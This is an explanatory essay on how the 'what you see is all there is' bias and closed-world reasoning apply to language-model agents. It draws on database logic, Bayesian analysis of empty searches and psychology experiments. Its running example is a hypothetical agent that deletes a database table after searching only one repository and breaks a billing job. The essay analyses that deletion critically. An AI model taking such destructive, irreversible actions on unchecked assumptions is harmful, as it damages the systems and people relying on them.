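# "What You See Is All There Is" and Availability Bias: Human Counterparts of Closed-World Reasoning in AI Agents

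## The human bias, the agent's error and the comparison between them

"What you see is all there is" (WYSIATI) is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for people's habit of forming a view from the information at hand as if it were complete. He popularized the phrase in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Software agents built on language models make errors that look much the same. For example, an agent may search one place, find nothing, and continue as if there were nothing to find. The resemblance is hard to assess because several different failures can lead to the same wrong action.

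### A bias about missing information

Kahneman distinguishes automatic, effortless thinking, such as seeing that a face is angry, from slow, deliberate thinking that follows rules. WYSIATI belongs to the automatic kind. His lecture *The Marvels and the Flaws of Intuitive Thinking* (2011) describes a mechanism that makes the best possible story out of the information available and is largely insensitive to the information it lacks.

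People's confidence depends much more on how well the pieces of a story fit together than on how good or complete the evidence is. A little evidence can therefore produce more confidence than a lot, since a few facts rarely conflict. The book illustrates this by asking whether a woman described as intelligent and strong will be a good leader. "Yes" comes to mind at once, although the next two adjectives might have been "corrupt" and "cruel". That possibility does not occur to a reader who says yes.

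"What you see is all there is" means that only what people apprehend affects their judgment, as a contributor to the debate *Mind, rationality, and cognition* points out. This is a weaker claim than that people believe nothing else exists. A reader who judges a woman's leadership from a few traits would still say, if asked, that she has others. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, calls what the reader leaves out "unknown evidence", a variable whose value a person does not know but which ought to change that person's confidence if it came to light. Whether the woman is honest, for example, is unknown evidence about her leadership.

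Much of the literature, including Kahneman's own work, uses "what you see is all there is" more loosely than this. His lecture also applies the phrase to people who hear that a report is probably unreliable and still draw full inferences from it, even though they were given a reason to doubt it. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* applies it to "known unknowns" as well as to things that never cross anyone's mind. The strict sense covers only missing facts that do not come to mind at all, and it is more useful for a comparison with machines.

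*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) described a related shortcut, in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. Availability concerns which facts come to mind, while WYSIATI is the failure to allow for the facts that don't.

### Agents, context and hidden state

An agent is a large language model (LLM) that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing further actions. The tools are ordinary programs, such as a file search, a database query or an e-mail client. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

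The model's context is the text it has before it when it answers or acts. For an agent this includes the instructions, the descriptions of the tools, any documents loaded along the way, and the history of what it has done so far. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, write the context at step *t* as

*c*ₜ = (τ, *a*₀, *o*₀, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁),

where τ is the task, each *a* is an action and each *o* is the observation that the environment returned. Whatever the agent has learned about this particular environment has to be somewhere in that list. The model also carries general knowledge from its training, and that matters later on: training can supply the information that companies often run scheduled jobs, but hardly that this company runs one on the first of the month.

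Hidden state is the set of facts about the environment that bear on the agent's action but are not in its context. The standard mathematical model is the partially observable Markov decision process. The agent's action moves the environment from state *s*ₜ to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁, and the agent receives only an observation *o*ₜ₊₁ that depends on the new state and may reveal little of it. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company's digital workspace in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*. Its full state may comprise millions of files along with service configurations and system logs, which is generally too much to fit in a context even where access rules would allow it. Most of that state is irrelevant to any one action, and trouble comes from the small part that is relevant but that no observation has yet shown.

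Test environments deliberately hide some information from the agent. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), where agents work with customer-management software, the agent sees the conversation and the results of its tool calls, but never the raw customer database. Acting does not necessarily reveal what is hidden, either. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) notes that deleting a file can change the state of the environment without producing any informative output.

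Suppose a user asks an agent to delete an unused database table. The agent searches one code repository for the table's name, finds no program that reads it, and deletes it. The deletion runs without errors. But a monthly invoicing job in another repository, which the agent never opened, reads the table, and nobody notices the problem until the job's next run fails.

The monthly job is hidden state. The agent searched the repository correctly, and no program there reads the table. Its mistake was to conclude that no program anywhere reads it.

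### Three rules for reading an absence

Computer scientists had studied that step long before language models existed. The closed-world assumption is the rule that whatever is not recorded, and cannot be derived from the record, is false. It goes back to Raymond Reiter of the University of British Columbia. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, a technical report that came out as a book chapter in 1978, used an airline's database to explain it. If the database has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, one concludes that it does not. In symbols, where *DB* is the database and *P* a simple positive statement,

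if *DB* ⊬ *P*, then assume ¬*P*.

That is, failing to prove *P* counts as grounds for "not *P*".

The closed-world assumption keeps a database small, because negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones. Without it, an airline would have to list every pair of cities that each flight does not connect. Reiter acknowledged that the assumption requires "total knowledge about the domain", but he thought most applications of the time met that condition.

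Under the open-world assumption, anything that is not recorded and cannot be derived from the record is unknown. Reiter illustrated the contrast with closed-world reasoning using a school of four teachers, whose records show that two of them teach a certain student. Someone using closed-world reasoning would conclude that the other two do not teach that student. Someone using open-world reasoning could not conclude this for any of the four, because the records don't rule out that the other two also teach the student.

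Treating a record as complete can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the company's files contain a note that either the billing job or the audit job reads the table. Neither claim can be proved by itself, so the closed-world rule makes both false, which contradicts the note. Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent database made up only of Horn clauses, which are statements containing at most one positive claim. The note is not a Horn clause because it contains two.

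Between the two rules lies the local closed-world assumption, on which absence means false only for the kinds of fact for which the record is declared complete. Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built a planning program around this idea for a "softbot", a software robot that operated a Unix computer. The softbot could not assume that its records covered everything. Some commands, though, return exhaustive lists: `ls -a` prints the name of every file in a directory. After running it, the softbot stored the names and, in a separate database, a note that its list for that directory was complete. To answer a later question it went through the following steps:

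1. If the fact is in the main database, return the truth value stored there.
2. If it is not, look for a completeness note that covers the question. If there is one, the answer is false.
3. Otherwise the answer is unknown.

*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) shows how an agent benefits from not assuming that its records are complete. Someone asks the softbot to send memos to "Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). Its records contain one Mitchell there, but there may be others, so it runs a command that lists every Mitchell at the university and asks the user to choose if there are several. An agent can also lose complete knowledge it once had. Golden and colleagues point out that an agent that knows the length of every file in a directory no longer does once it compresses one of them.

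Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, apply the same three rules to agents built on language models. In their example, a service has passed its unit tests, but the record does not mention whether it is approved for deployment. If the record of approvals is complete, the service is not approved, but if it is incomplete, the approval is unknown. The visible facts are the same in both cases, so answering correctly also requires knowing whether the record is complete.

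In the table example the rules come out like this:

| Rule | What "no reader found" amounts to | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | No program reads the table | Delete it |
| Open-world | Whether any program reads the table is unknown | Look further, or ask |
| Local closed-world, with only the searched repository complete | No program in that repository reads it; the rest is unknown | Search the other places, or ask |

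The agent behaved as if the top row applied, though nobody had declared the record complete. Closed-world reasoning is cautious in some cases and reckless in others. Reading silence as "no" holds an action back in the deployment approval example, but lets a destructive action through in the table example.

The closed-world assumption differs from WYSIATI, although the two can lead to identical behaviour. Somebody adopts the assumption as a convention for a particular record and can defend or withdraw it, whereas a person showing WYSIATI never considers whether the information is complete.

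### Three kinds of error

The agent could have deleted the table for quite different reasons, and a log that shows only a search followed by a deletion may not be enough to identify which one applied.

**The unconsidered fact.** The agent chooses without considering that there could be a reader outside the repository. Of the three errors, only this one is WYSIATI in the strict sense. "Never came to mind" has a reasonably clear meaning for a person, but for a model it has to be judged by two observable signs: the possibility appears nowhere in the text the model produces, and it makes no difference to what the model does. Neither sign is conclusive, since a model's written reasoning may leave out things that influenced its action.

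**The uncorrected fact.** The agent writes that other systems might depend on the table, then deletes it without searching further or lowering its stated confidence. Human experiments can use a reminder to distinguish this failure to allow for a known gap from the unconsidered fact. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020), reminding participants of the numbers they could not see reduced their neglect of them by about half, which suggests that for many participants those numbers had not come to mind. Deleting the table after such a remark is not always an error. If the agent had good grounds for thinking it very unlikely that another system read the table, the deletion was a reasonable risk, even though it turned out badly.

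In this version, the agent has the relevant fact but doesn't use it. Forty steps before the agent deletes the table, a tool returns a long list of scheduled jobs that includes the monthly invoice job. Reminding the agent that information may be missing would not address this error, because the job is in its context and is no longer hidden state.

Jiang and colleagues make a similar distinction, but use two categories where the table example needs three. They call a failure "incomplete" when the required information never entered the context, and "overlooked" when the agent's action contradicts information already there. One of their incomplete cases resembles the invented one: an agent that must delete a payment card across several applications deletes it in one, assumes that no other application stores a card, and never checks. Jiang and colleagues sorted 30 failed runs from each of two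 test environments, all with the model GPT-5-mini. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, 11 failures were incomplete and 10 overlooked. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, 8 were incomplete and 20 overlooked. These are small samples from a single model, but they are enough to show that when an agent fails to take account of a fact, the cause is often not WYSIATI. The "incomplete" category also includes both unconsidered and uncorrected facts, so WYSIATI accounts for at most 11 of the sampled failures in AppWorld and 8 in ALFWorld.

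Another way to separate the causes is to give models the missing facts and see what improves. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) compares the plans models make when they must ask a person for hidden facts with those they make when told everything. Their loss scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.60 to 0.98 when they had to ask and from 0.03 to 0.26 when they had all the facts. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to obtain information rather than from being unable to use it. The comparison does not show whether a model that did not ask had failed to detect the gap or had detected it and proceeded anyway.

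### Inheritance and remedies

The likeness between the human bias and the agent's error could have several sources. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, much of it by people who judged from partial information without saying so, and a model might pick up the habit from them. The error might also have causes with no human counterpart, such as training that rewards finished tasks over careful checks, or the limit on how much a context can hold. Any of these could lead an agent to delete the table, and the deletion would look the same in each case.

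The other, practical question is whether remedies that help people, such as checklists or asking what is missing, also help models and agents. The answer need not depend on where the error comes from. A checklist item such as "search every repository and the job scheduler" could save the table whether or not the agent's error has anything to do with human psychology. A general prompt to consider what might be missing is less certain to help. It could work when the agent hasn't considered a fact, but it gives an agent that has already noted the gap and gone ahead no new reason to stop, and it does nothing to remind the agent of the invoice job from forty steps earlier.

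## When it is reasonable to treat the unseen as absent

When an agent searches for programs that read a table and finds none, it has evidence that none exist. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find such a program if there was one. Probability theory quantifies this relationship, which gives a standard for telling a sound conclusion from a biased one.

### What an empty search is worth

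Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a thing exists, and let *d* be the probability that the search finds it if it does exist. Assume that the search never reports something that isn't there. It can then come back empty in two ways:

1. The thing exists and the search misses it. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *d*).
2. The thing does not exist. The probability of this is 1 − *p*, since the search is then certain to find nothing.

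The total probability of an empty search is the sum of the two:

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) = 1 − *pd*.

The probability that the thing exists after all is the share of this total that comes from missing it:

P(exists | nothing found) = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence. When *d* is 1, the answer is zero, as under the closed-world assumption. When *d* is 0, the answer is *p*, so the search has changed nothing.

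Suppose 30% of the tables that look unused have a program that reads them (*p* = 0.3). A thorough search of the company's repositories and job scheduler finds 90% of these readers (*d* = 0.9), and a search of one repository finds 20% (*d* = 0.2). Out of 1,000 tables, 300 have a reader. The thorough search misses 30 of these, so it finds nothing for those 30 and for the 700 tables without a reader. When it finds nothing, the chance that the table has a reader is therefore 30/730, about 4%. The narrow search misses 240, so the chance is 240/940, about 26%.

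Whether the agent should delete the table also depends on how bad a wrong deletion would be compared with checking further. Suppose it would be 20 times as bad as making one more check that would settle the matter, such as asking whoever manages the company's data. After the thorough search, deleting at once has an expected loss of about 0.8 checks (20 × 0.041), which is less than one check, so the agent should delete. After the narrow search, the expected loss is about 5.1 checks, so it should look further. The break-even point is a 5% chance of a remaining reader, and with *p* = 0.3 a search needs a *d* of about 0.88 to reach it. If a wrong deletion were 100 times as bad as a check, even the thorough search would not be enough to justify deleting.

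Even a careful search has a low *d* if it covers only a small share of the places to look. If one repository holds a fifth of the programs that might read the table, a flawless search of that repository has a *d* of 0.2, and repeating the search does not raise *d*.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Failing to find evidence of something lowers the probability that it exists, though perhaps only slightly, whenever the evidence was more likely to turn up if the thing existed than if it did not. Stephens (2011) shows this in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*. In such cases, the popular motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used the motto about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

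The motto does hold for someone who never looked, and when something would have hidden the evidence. In Stephens's example, a lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is normally a sign that no bear has visited, but not if a friend staying there likes to cover tracks up. Similarly, Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbits the Sun and is too small to detect from Earth. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023) explain in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* that we would lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it was there. The reason to disbelieve in it is therefore that it was very improbable to begin with.

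Missing evidence can support a good argument, such as "this drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects". Yet logic textbooks have long listed the "argument from ignorance", which goes back to John Locke, as a fallacy. Their standard example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to the low prior probability of ghosts and to tests that would be poor at detecting them. Their calculation adds one term to the one above, to account for tests that sometimes report a thing that isn't there.

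Records differ in the same way as tests. Stenning and van Lambalgen (2008), in *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science*, compare a train timetable with a telephone directory. A timetable lists only the trains that run, and passengers rightly infer that there is no train between two neighbouring entries. But they shouldn't infer that a person missing from the directory has no telephone, because the number may be unlisted. Even the timetable is complete only for some questions. A trainspotter who wants to see every passing train can't rely on it, because out-of-service trains also use the track.

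Completeness can also be a matter of degree. Hahn and colleagues imagine someone asking whether Smith is coming to the staff picnic, and the organiser replying that Smith hasn't said he's *not* coming. This means very little if nobody has answered the invitation yet, but if everybody has, Smith is coming. Between these extremes, confidence should rise with the share of people who have replied. The softbot's completeness notes, by contrast, could record only that information was complete, not how close to complete it was.

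People seem to follow these principles at least roughly. In Oaksford and Hahn's experiment, participants found an argument from missing evidence more convincing when it rested on 50 tests than when it rested on one. Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments based on a timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and a newspaper archive. The students always found what a record left out less convincing than what it stated, but the size of the difference varied by record. These results show that people's judgments move in the right direction, but not that people estimate *d* accurately. The experimenters also told participants which piece of evidence was missing, so participants didn't have to notice the gap themselves.

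### "If it were true, I would have heard"

A person's own memory is also a record, and often the only one available. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975) studied how people draw conclusions from memory so that they could build the same kinds of reasoning into SCHOLAR, a computer program that taught geography by conversation. Geography is an "open world", in which nobody knows all the facts, but it contains closed sets, such as the US states. Most American adults know that Moldavia is not a US state because they would recognise every state, even though they may be unable to list them all. They cannot be as sure that no American town is called Moldavia. Which sets are closed depends on what each person knows.

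Where a set is open, people sometimes fall back on what Collins and colleagues call a lack-of-knowledge inference: if this were true, I would know it. One of their examples is a man who was asked whether any South American country besides Venezuela had oil. He replied, "Not particularly." They suggest that he got there as follows:

1. He found no other South American country linked with oil in his memory.
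2. He assumed that most countries do not produce oil.
3. He remembered oil as fairly important for Venezuela.
4. He remembered facts about the other countries that were less important than that, so he would surely have known if they produced oil.

He was wrong, because other South American countries were making money from oil, though much less than Venezuela. In the formula's terms, his memory had a high *d* for a large oil industry and a low *d* for a small one, but his answer ruled out both.

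Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested whether people adjust for such differences. Fourteen undergraduates rated how likely various events were, such as a niece ever having seen a robin, on a scale from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). Their average rating was 1.26 when they knew nothing about what the person remembered, and it fell to −0.78 when they learned that the person could not remember the event.

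The rating was lower when the person who could not remember was an expert on the subject (−1.46) than a novice (−0.10). Ratings also fell more for memorable events (from 2.39 to −0.97) than for forgettable ones (from 0.12 to −0.59). Both patterns fit the formula, since *d* is higher for experts and for striking events. However, the sample was small, and the students were judging invented characters rather than their own memories.

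How people judge the completeness of their own knowledge is less clear. A second experiment by Gentner and Collins ruled out one explanation, that people go by how many similar facts they can recall. SCHOLAR did work in roughly this way. When it was asked whether Guyana produced rubber, its answer depended partly on how much it had stored about Guyana's other farm products.

Collins and colleagues also describe a cruder shortcut, the "uniqueness assumption". When people can recall only one item, they assume it is the only one. One person, asked whether Philadelphia is in New Jersey, said no, it's in Pennsylvania. That reasoning works only if there is just one Philadelphia, but there is at least one more, in Mississippi. Unlike a lack-of-knowledge inference, the uniqueness assumption doesn't involve even a rough estimate of what one would have known, which makes it closer to WYSIATI.

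### Obstacles that nobody mentions

People also apply closed-world reasoning to things that might go wrong. Someone turning on a light hardly ever checks the bulb, the switch or the electricity supply first. Stenning and van Lambalgen argue that an everyday rule of the form "if A, then B" means "if A, and nothing abnormal is going on, then B". People assume that nothing is abnormal unless they see a sign that something is. Nobody could act without some such assumption, because the list of possible obstacles is endless.

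Stenning and van Lambalgen use this idea to explain the suppression task, an experiment that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989. Participants read that if a woman has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she does have an essay to write. In a later version of the experiment, by Dieussaert and colleagues, about 90% concluded that she would study late. When participants also read "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 60% drew that conclusion. This conflicts with classical logic, in which an extra premise can never cancel a valid conclusion. Byrne took the effect as evidence against the theory that people reason by applying formal rules.

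Stenning and van Lambalgen reply that people may be following the rules of a different logic:

1. They read the first sentence as "if she has an essay and nothing abnormal is going on, she will study late".
2. They know of nothing abnormal, so they assume there is nothing, and conclude that she will study late.
3. The sentence about opening hours brings up a possible abnormality, a closed library.
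4. The rule becomes "if she has an essay and the library is open, she will study late". Nobody has told them whether the library is open, so the conclusion no longer follows.

A different extra sentence, "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library", gives a second reason to go rather than an obstacle. It left the figure at 94%, as the account predicts. The account also covers an inference that classical logic counts as a fallacy. About half of the participants concluded that a woman with no essay to write would not study late, which makes sense if the essay is the only reason they know of. Mentioning the textbook cut that share to 22%.

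*The Suppression Task Revisited* (2005) repeated Byrne's experiment but let participants answer in their own words, and most patterns of answers fitted a version of the closed-world account. But some people Stenning and van Lambalgen interviewed did not reason this way. They would not draw even the original conclusion, because they could think of circumstances that would keep the woman from the library.

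Other psychologists explain the task with probabilities. They argue that people never took the first sentence as certain, and that the remark about opening hours lowers their estimate of the chance that the woman studies late. Stenning and van Lambalgen object that people must first decide which factors to include in the calculation. Suppose the woman has a 95% chance of studying late if the library is open, and the library has an 80% chance of being open. The chance that she studies there is 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%. Someone who had allowed for closures from the start would have said 76% before hearing about opening hours, and the remark would not have changed their answer unless they took it as a hint that the library might be shut. Some of the people who changed their minds had probably not considered the library's hours until they heard the remark.

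### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The formula for an empty search has the same limitation, because *p* has to apply to some hypothesis. An agent that has never thought of an invoicing job has no *p* for one and cannot estimate how likely its search was to find one.

A broader hypothesis, such as "some program reads this table", helps somewhat because it covers the invoicing job even if the agent has never thought about invoices. In philosophy of science, the catch-all hypothesis is the claim that the truth is something not on one's list. The probabilities of all the possibilities must add up to 1, so leaving out the catch-all amounts to giving it a probability of zero. No evidence can then raise that probability, because when *p* is zero the formula returns zero for any value of *d*.

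A small catch-all probability for unlisted possibilities can change an agent's decision. Suppose an agent deciding whether to delete a table lists every kind of reader it can think of and puts the chance that one of them exists at 25%. If one did exist, the agent's search would find it 95% of the time. After an empty search, the chance falls to 1.6%, below the 5% break-even point, so the agent deletes the table.

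Now suppose the agent had also given a 5% chance to a reader not on its list, which its search could not find. After the same empty search, the chance of a reader on the list is still 1.6%, but the chance of one off the list has risen to 6.6%, because finding nothing in the places one thought to look makes the other places relatively more likely. The total is about 8%, so the agent should check further.

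The difficulty is estimating the 5%. If 3 of a company's last 60 deletions broke something that nobody had listed, 5% is a fair starting point, but a new kind of situation may have no such record. Nobody can search specifically for a possibility they haven't thought of, although some checks catch many kinds of surprises. Blocking access to the table for a month would reveal the invoicing job even if nobody had thought of it, and would do less damage than deleting the data.

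Economists and logicians have developed formal models of unawareness. On one common definition, a person is unaware of a fact if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. By this definition, an agent that writes "other systems might depend on this table" is uncertain whether they do, rather than unaware of the possibility.

In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that, under mild conditions, the standard model of knowledge cannot represent unawareness. In that model, a person knows whatever is true in every state of the world that she cannot rule out. "Either an invoicing job reads the table or none does" is true in every state, so everyone knows it, and the model cannot describe someone who has never thought of invoicing jobs. Later models avoid this by giving each person her own, shorter list of possibilities.

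These models also need a rule for updating probabilities when the list of possibilities grows. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", in which the old possibilities keep their odds relative to one another and all shrink in proportion to make room for the new one. If an agent gave 30% to a reader and 70% to no reader, and then gives 10% to a kind of reader it has just discovered, the old figures become 27% and 63%. The rule gives no basis for choosing 10% rather than 1%. It can also go wrong when the discovery is evidence about the old possibilities. For example, if the agent finds out that the company has moved most of its programs to a new repository, a reader in the old one becomes less likely.

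### What counts as an error

After the thorough search, about 4 in 100 deletions will turn out badly. The agent is still right to delete, because another check at that point would take more effort than the expected reduction in loss justifies. It is fair to judge the agent by whether it acted sensibly on what it knew and could reasonably have worked out at the time.

By that test, an agent can go wrong by misjudging *d*, as when it treats a search of one repository as if it covered the whole company. It can also judge *d* correctly but ignore how much harm a mistake would do. Deleting the table despite a 26% chance that something still reads it is a mistake if a wrong deletion is 20 times as bad as having to run a check. It would be reasonable if a backup made a wrong deletion only twice as bad, because the expected loss would then be about half the loss from running a check.

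In the strict WYSIATI case, the agent never thinks of the hypothesis, so it makes no estimate. This is not always an error, because no one can think of everything. But an agent that knew companies commonly run scheduled jobs had good reason to ask whether one of them read the table. If the table had instead been read by something that nothing in the agent's context or training suggested, missing it would have been bad luck, though the agent could still have allowed for surprises in general.

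## Experiments on people who judge from partial information

Someone who hears one side of a quarrel has to keep the missing side in mind without help and work out what it would have changed, unlike the students who judged arguments from timetables and library catalogues. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this by giving some participants part of the evidence and comparing their answers with those of participants who had all of it.

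### One side of a lawsuit

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave 137 students at San Jose State University six cases based on real ones. In one, David Thornton, a union representative, visits a drugstore to talk to its employees. The manager tells him that he may see them only in a back room during their breaks, a rule that the union's contract allows but that nobody has enforced before. Thornton refuses to comply, and the manager calls the police, who handcuff him and charge him with trespassing. The charges are dropped, and Thornton sues for false arrest.

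Every student read a paragraph of background on each case. One group, the jury, also read both sides' arguments and voted for one side. The other students read only the plaintiff's arguments for two cases, only the defendant's for two more, and only the background for the remaining two. Everyone then guessed how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff, and gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number.

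The researchers made it easy for the students to allow for the missing side. They told them repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides, and that each student had been assigned a side at random. The arguments added no facts to the background and were predictable, so anyone who had read Thornton's argument could guess that the store would cite the contract.

| What the students read | Mean guess (jurors out of 20) | Mean width of 90% range (jurors) | Mean size of error (percentage points of the jury vote) |
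|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 10.8 | 21 |
| Plaintiff's side | 12.3 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Defendant's side | 9.5 | 10.3 | 18 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 11.1 | 18 |

Students' guesses favored the side they had read, and the two one-sided groups differed by an average of 2.8 votes. This gap varied widely between cases. In one, the two groups' guesses were 15.1 and 9.2, and in another they were 11.4 and 10.9. The bias was strongest where the jury was closely divided and both sides had persuasive arguments, which is also where the missing side had most to add.

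This study is usually remembered for finding that students who had read one side were more confident than the jury. Their ranges were narrower, averaging 10.4 jurors against the jury's 11.1. They should have been wider, because these students were unsure about the missing arguments as well as about the jurors. Brenner and colleagues attribute the result to coherence, since one lawyer's arguments fit together better than the conflicting arguments of two.

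Retellings tend to exaggerate this effect. The difference was 0.7 of a juror, while individual students' ranges typically differed from their group's average by about three jurors. In a second experiment, Stanford University students read both sides of the same six cases and gave ranges averaging 8.8 jurors. That average differed from the fully informed students' average in the first experiment by more than three times the 0.7 difference between reading one side and reading both. The safer conclusion is that reading only one side did not make people less confident, although it should have.

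More information does not always lower confidence. In a 1965 study by psychologist Stuart Oskamp, people became more confident as they learned more, although their accuracy hardly changed. Brenner and colleagues point out that the added information mostly agreed with what people already had. When other researchers gave people conflicting facts about a baseball team, such as good pitching and poor hitting, people generally widened their estimated ranges for the team's number of wins.

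Accuracy suffered less consistently. Students who had read only the plaintiff's side made larger errors than the jury, but those who had read only the defendant's side did just as well as the jury. This was partly luck, because even fully informed students overestimated the plaintiff's share of the vote by 9 percentage points on average, and a lean towards the defendant offset that mistake.

Brenner and colleagues repeated the test with 203 students who watched videos of actors playing the lawyers in the two civil cases. Each side spoke for nearly four minutes. On average, students who heard only the plaintiff's side guessed 12.6, those who heard only the defendant's side guessed 7.7, and those who heard both guessed 9.9. The ranges given by students who heard one side were again 0.7 of a juror narrower than those given by students who heard both.

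The last experiment tested a remedy. All 149 students read one side of each civil case, but half of them first rated whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This question reduced the gap between the two sides' readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The remaining gap may not all be error, since readers also learn how strong their side's arguments are.

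The ratings help to explain the bias. When asked to rate the unseen side on a five-point scale where 3 meant equally strong, students gave it an average of 2.8, so they hardly underrated it. Without the question, they had apparently not considered its strength carefully, even though they knew it existed.

Most of these students also knew the principle that the earlier groups' ranges had violated: 60% said that they would be more confident if they had seen both sides, and 25% said less confident. People also misjudge how much evidence they use, as Klein and O'Brien (2018) reported in *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*. A replication project published in 2024 repeated 26 online experiments, 14 of which gave a significant result in the original direction. The project recorded a successful replication of Klein and O'Brien's study.

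The lean in the lawsuit study appeared in all three experiments that tested it, but its size varied. For the same two civil cases, the gap was about 3.6 votes in the first experiment, 4.9 with the videos and 7.1 among the Stanford students who did not rate the other side. The evidence for narrower ranges is weaker because it comes from two small differences found by one team. Only one experiment supports the effect of the rating question, but the effect was large.

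### Numbers that a program withholds

Nobody can say exactly how much weight a missing legal argument deserves. Enke avoided this problem by using numbers, so that each estimate has a correct answer to compare it with. His participants at the University of Bonn went through the following steps:

1. A computer draws six numbers. Each is equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. The task is to estimate their average.
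2. The participant sees one of the six, chosen at random, and guesses whether the average is above or below 100.
3. A program then shows some of the other five. After a guess of "above", it shows all those over 100, and adds lower ones only if it would otherwise show fewer than three. After a guess of "below", it does the reverse.
4. The participant estimates the average and can earn up to €18, depending on how close the estimate is.

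Participants knew the program's rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could start. In one round, the first number was 150, and the program then showed 110, 150 and 110 to those who had guessed "above". It withheld two numbers. Both had to be below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110.

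Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would have answered 520/4, or 130.

A control group saw the same four numbers, with two 70s on the screen in place of the withheld ones, so they had the same information without having to infer any of it. Their mean estimate was 109.8, almost exactly right, compared with 119.4 for the participants who had to infer the missing numbers.

Enke measured neglect by how far an estimate had moved from the correct answer towards the visible average:

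neglect = (estimate − correct estimate) / (visible average − correct estimate).

A score of 0 means that the participant fully corrected for the withheld numbers, and 1 means that the participant ignored them completely. The mean estimate of 119.4 gives a score of 0.47, and the average over all eight rounds was 0.49.

An average score near one half could mean that everybody corrects halfway, or that some people correct fully and others not at all. Enke found mostly the second pattern. For each participant, he estimated the score that matched the most answers. Across three versions of the experiment, 60% of participants were closest to 0 or 1.

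However, only 53% of participants answered consistently, meaning that at least three of their eight answers matched the same score. Of those, 87% scored exactly 0 or 1, so just under half of all participants fit the clean split, and hardly anyone consistently made a partial correction. The less consistent participants also neglected the withheld numbers, with an average score of 0.35, but how much they neglected them varied from round to round.

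Practice did not reduce neglect in a group that first completed six similar estimates and learned the true average after each pair. Lack of effort also explains little of the neglect. People who took longer showed less of it, but the relationship was so weak that moving from full neglect to full correction would correspond to about four extra minutes per estimate. Participants took 48 seconds on average, close to the control group's 52.

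### Whether the withheld numbers came to mind

A participant might answer 130 because the withheld numbers never came to mind, or because the participant thought of them but could not work out how to correct for them. These are the unconsidered and uncorrected errors from the table example. Enke ran three tests to tell them apart.

The first removed the need to correct for a slanted selection. The computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random, so the expected average of the withheld numbers was 100. If the visible four averaged 130, the best estimate for all eight was 115. Participants who remembered the withheld numbers but had trouble correcting for the slanted rule should have done well here. But about as many as before neglected the withheld numbers, and many again gave the average of the numbers they saw.

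Enke concludes that these people did not consider the withheld numbers at all. But someone who considered them and assumed they resembled the visible ones would give the same answer. That assumption is sensible for a random sample when nothing else is known, but it was a mistake in this experiment because participants knew that the numbers averaged 100 in the long run.

For the second test, Enke made the arithmetic harder without making the missing numbers harder to infer. In both versions, half of the possible draws were 70s. The other half were all 130s in the simple version, but 104, 114, 128, 136, 148 and 150 in the complex one. After a guess of "above", every withheld number in both versions had to be a 70. A participant might see 130 four times in the simple version, or 150, 104, 148 and 114 in the complex one.

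Mean neglect was 0.13 in the simple version and about 0.25 higher in the complex one. A version that kept the complex numbers but drew only two of them also produced less neglect than the complex version, at 0.22. Participants spent longer on the complex version, so they were not giving up sooner. According to Enke, adding up awkward numbers takes attention away from asking what is missing. Some people may also have noticed the missing 70s and left them out to keep the sum manageable.

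In the last test, participants read a reminder to also pay attention to the balls that the program did not show them. It appeared at the end of the instructions and on the screen where they made their estimates. Mean neglect fell by two fifths, from 0.50 to 0.30, and median neglect fell by four fifths, from 0.50 to 0.10, so whether the drop is "about half" depends on the measure.

The effect of the reminder is the most direct evidence that participants hadn't thought of the withheld numbers, since it contained no new information about the rule. But the reminder also showed them that the experimenter considered those numbers important, which might have led someone who had noticed the numbers and thought they didn't matter to change their answer.

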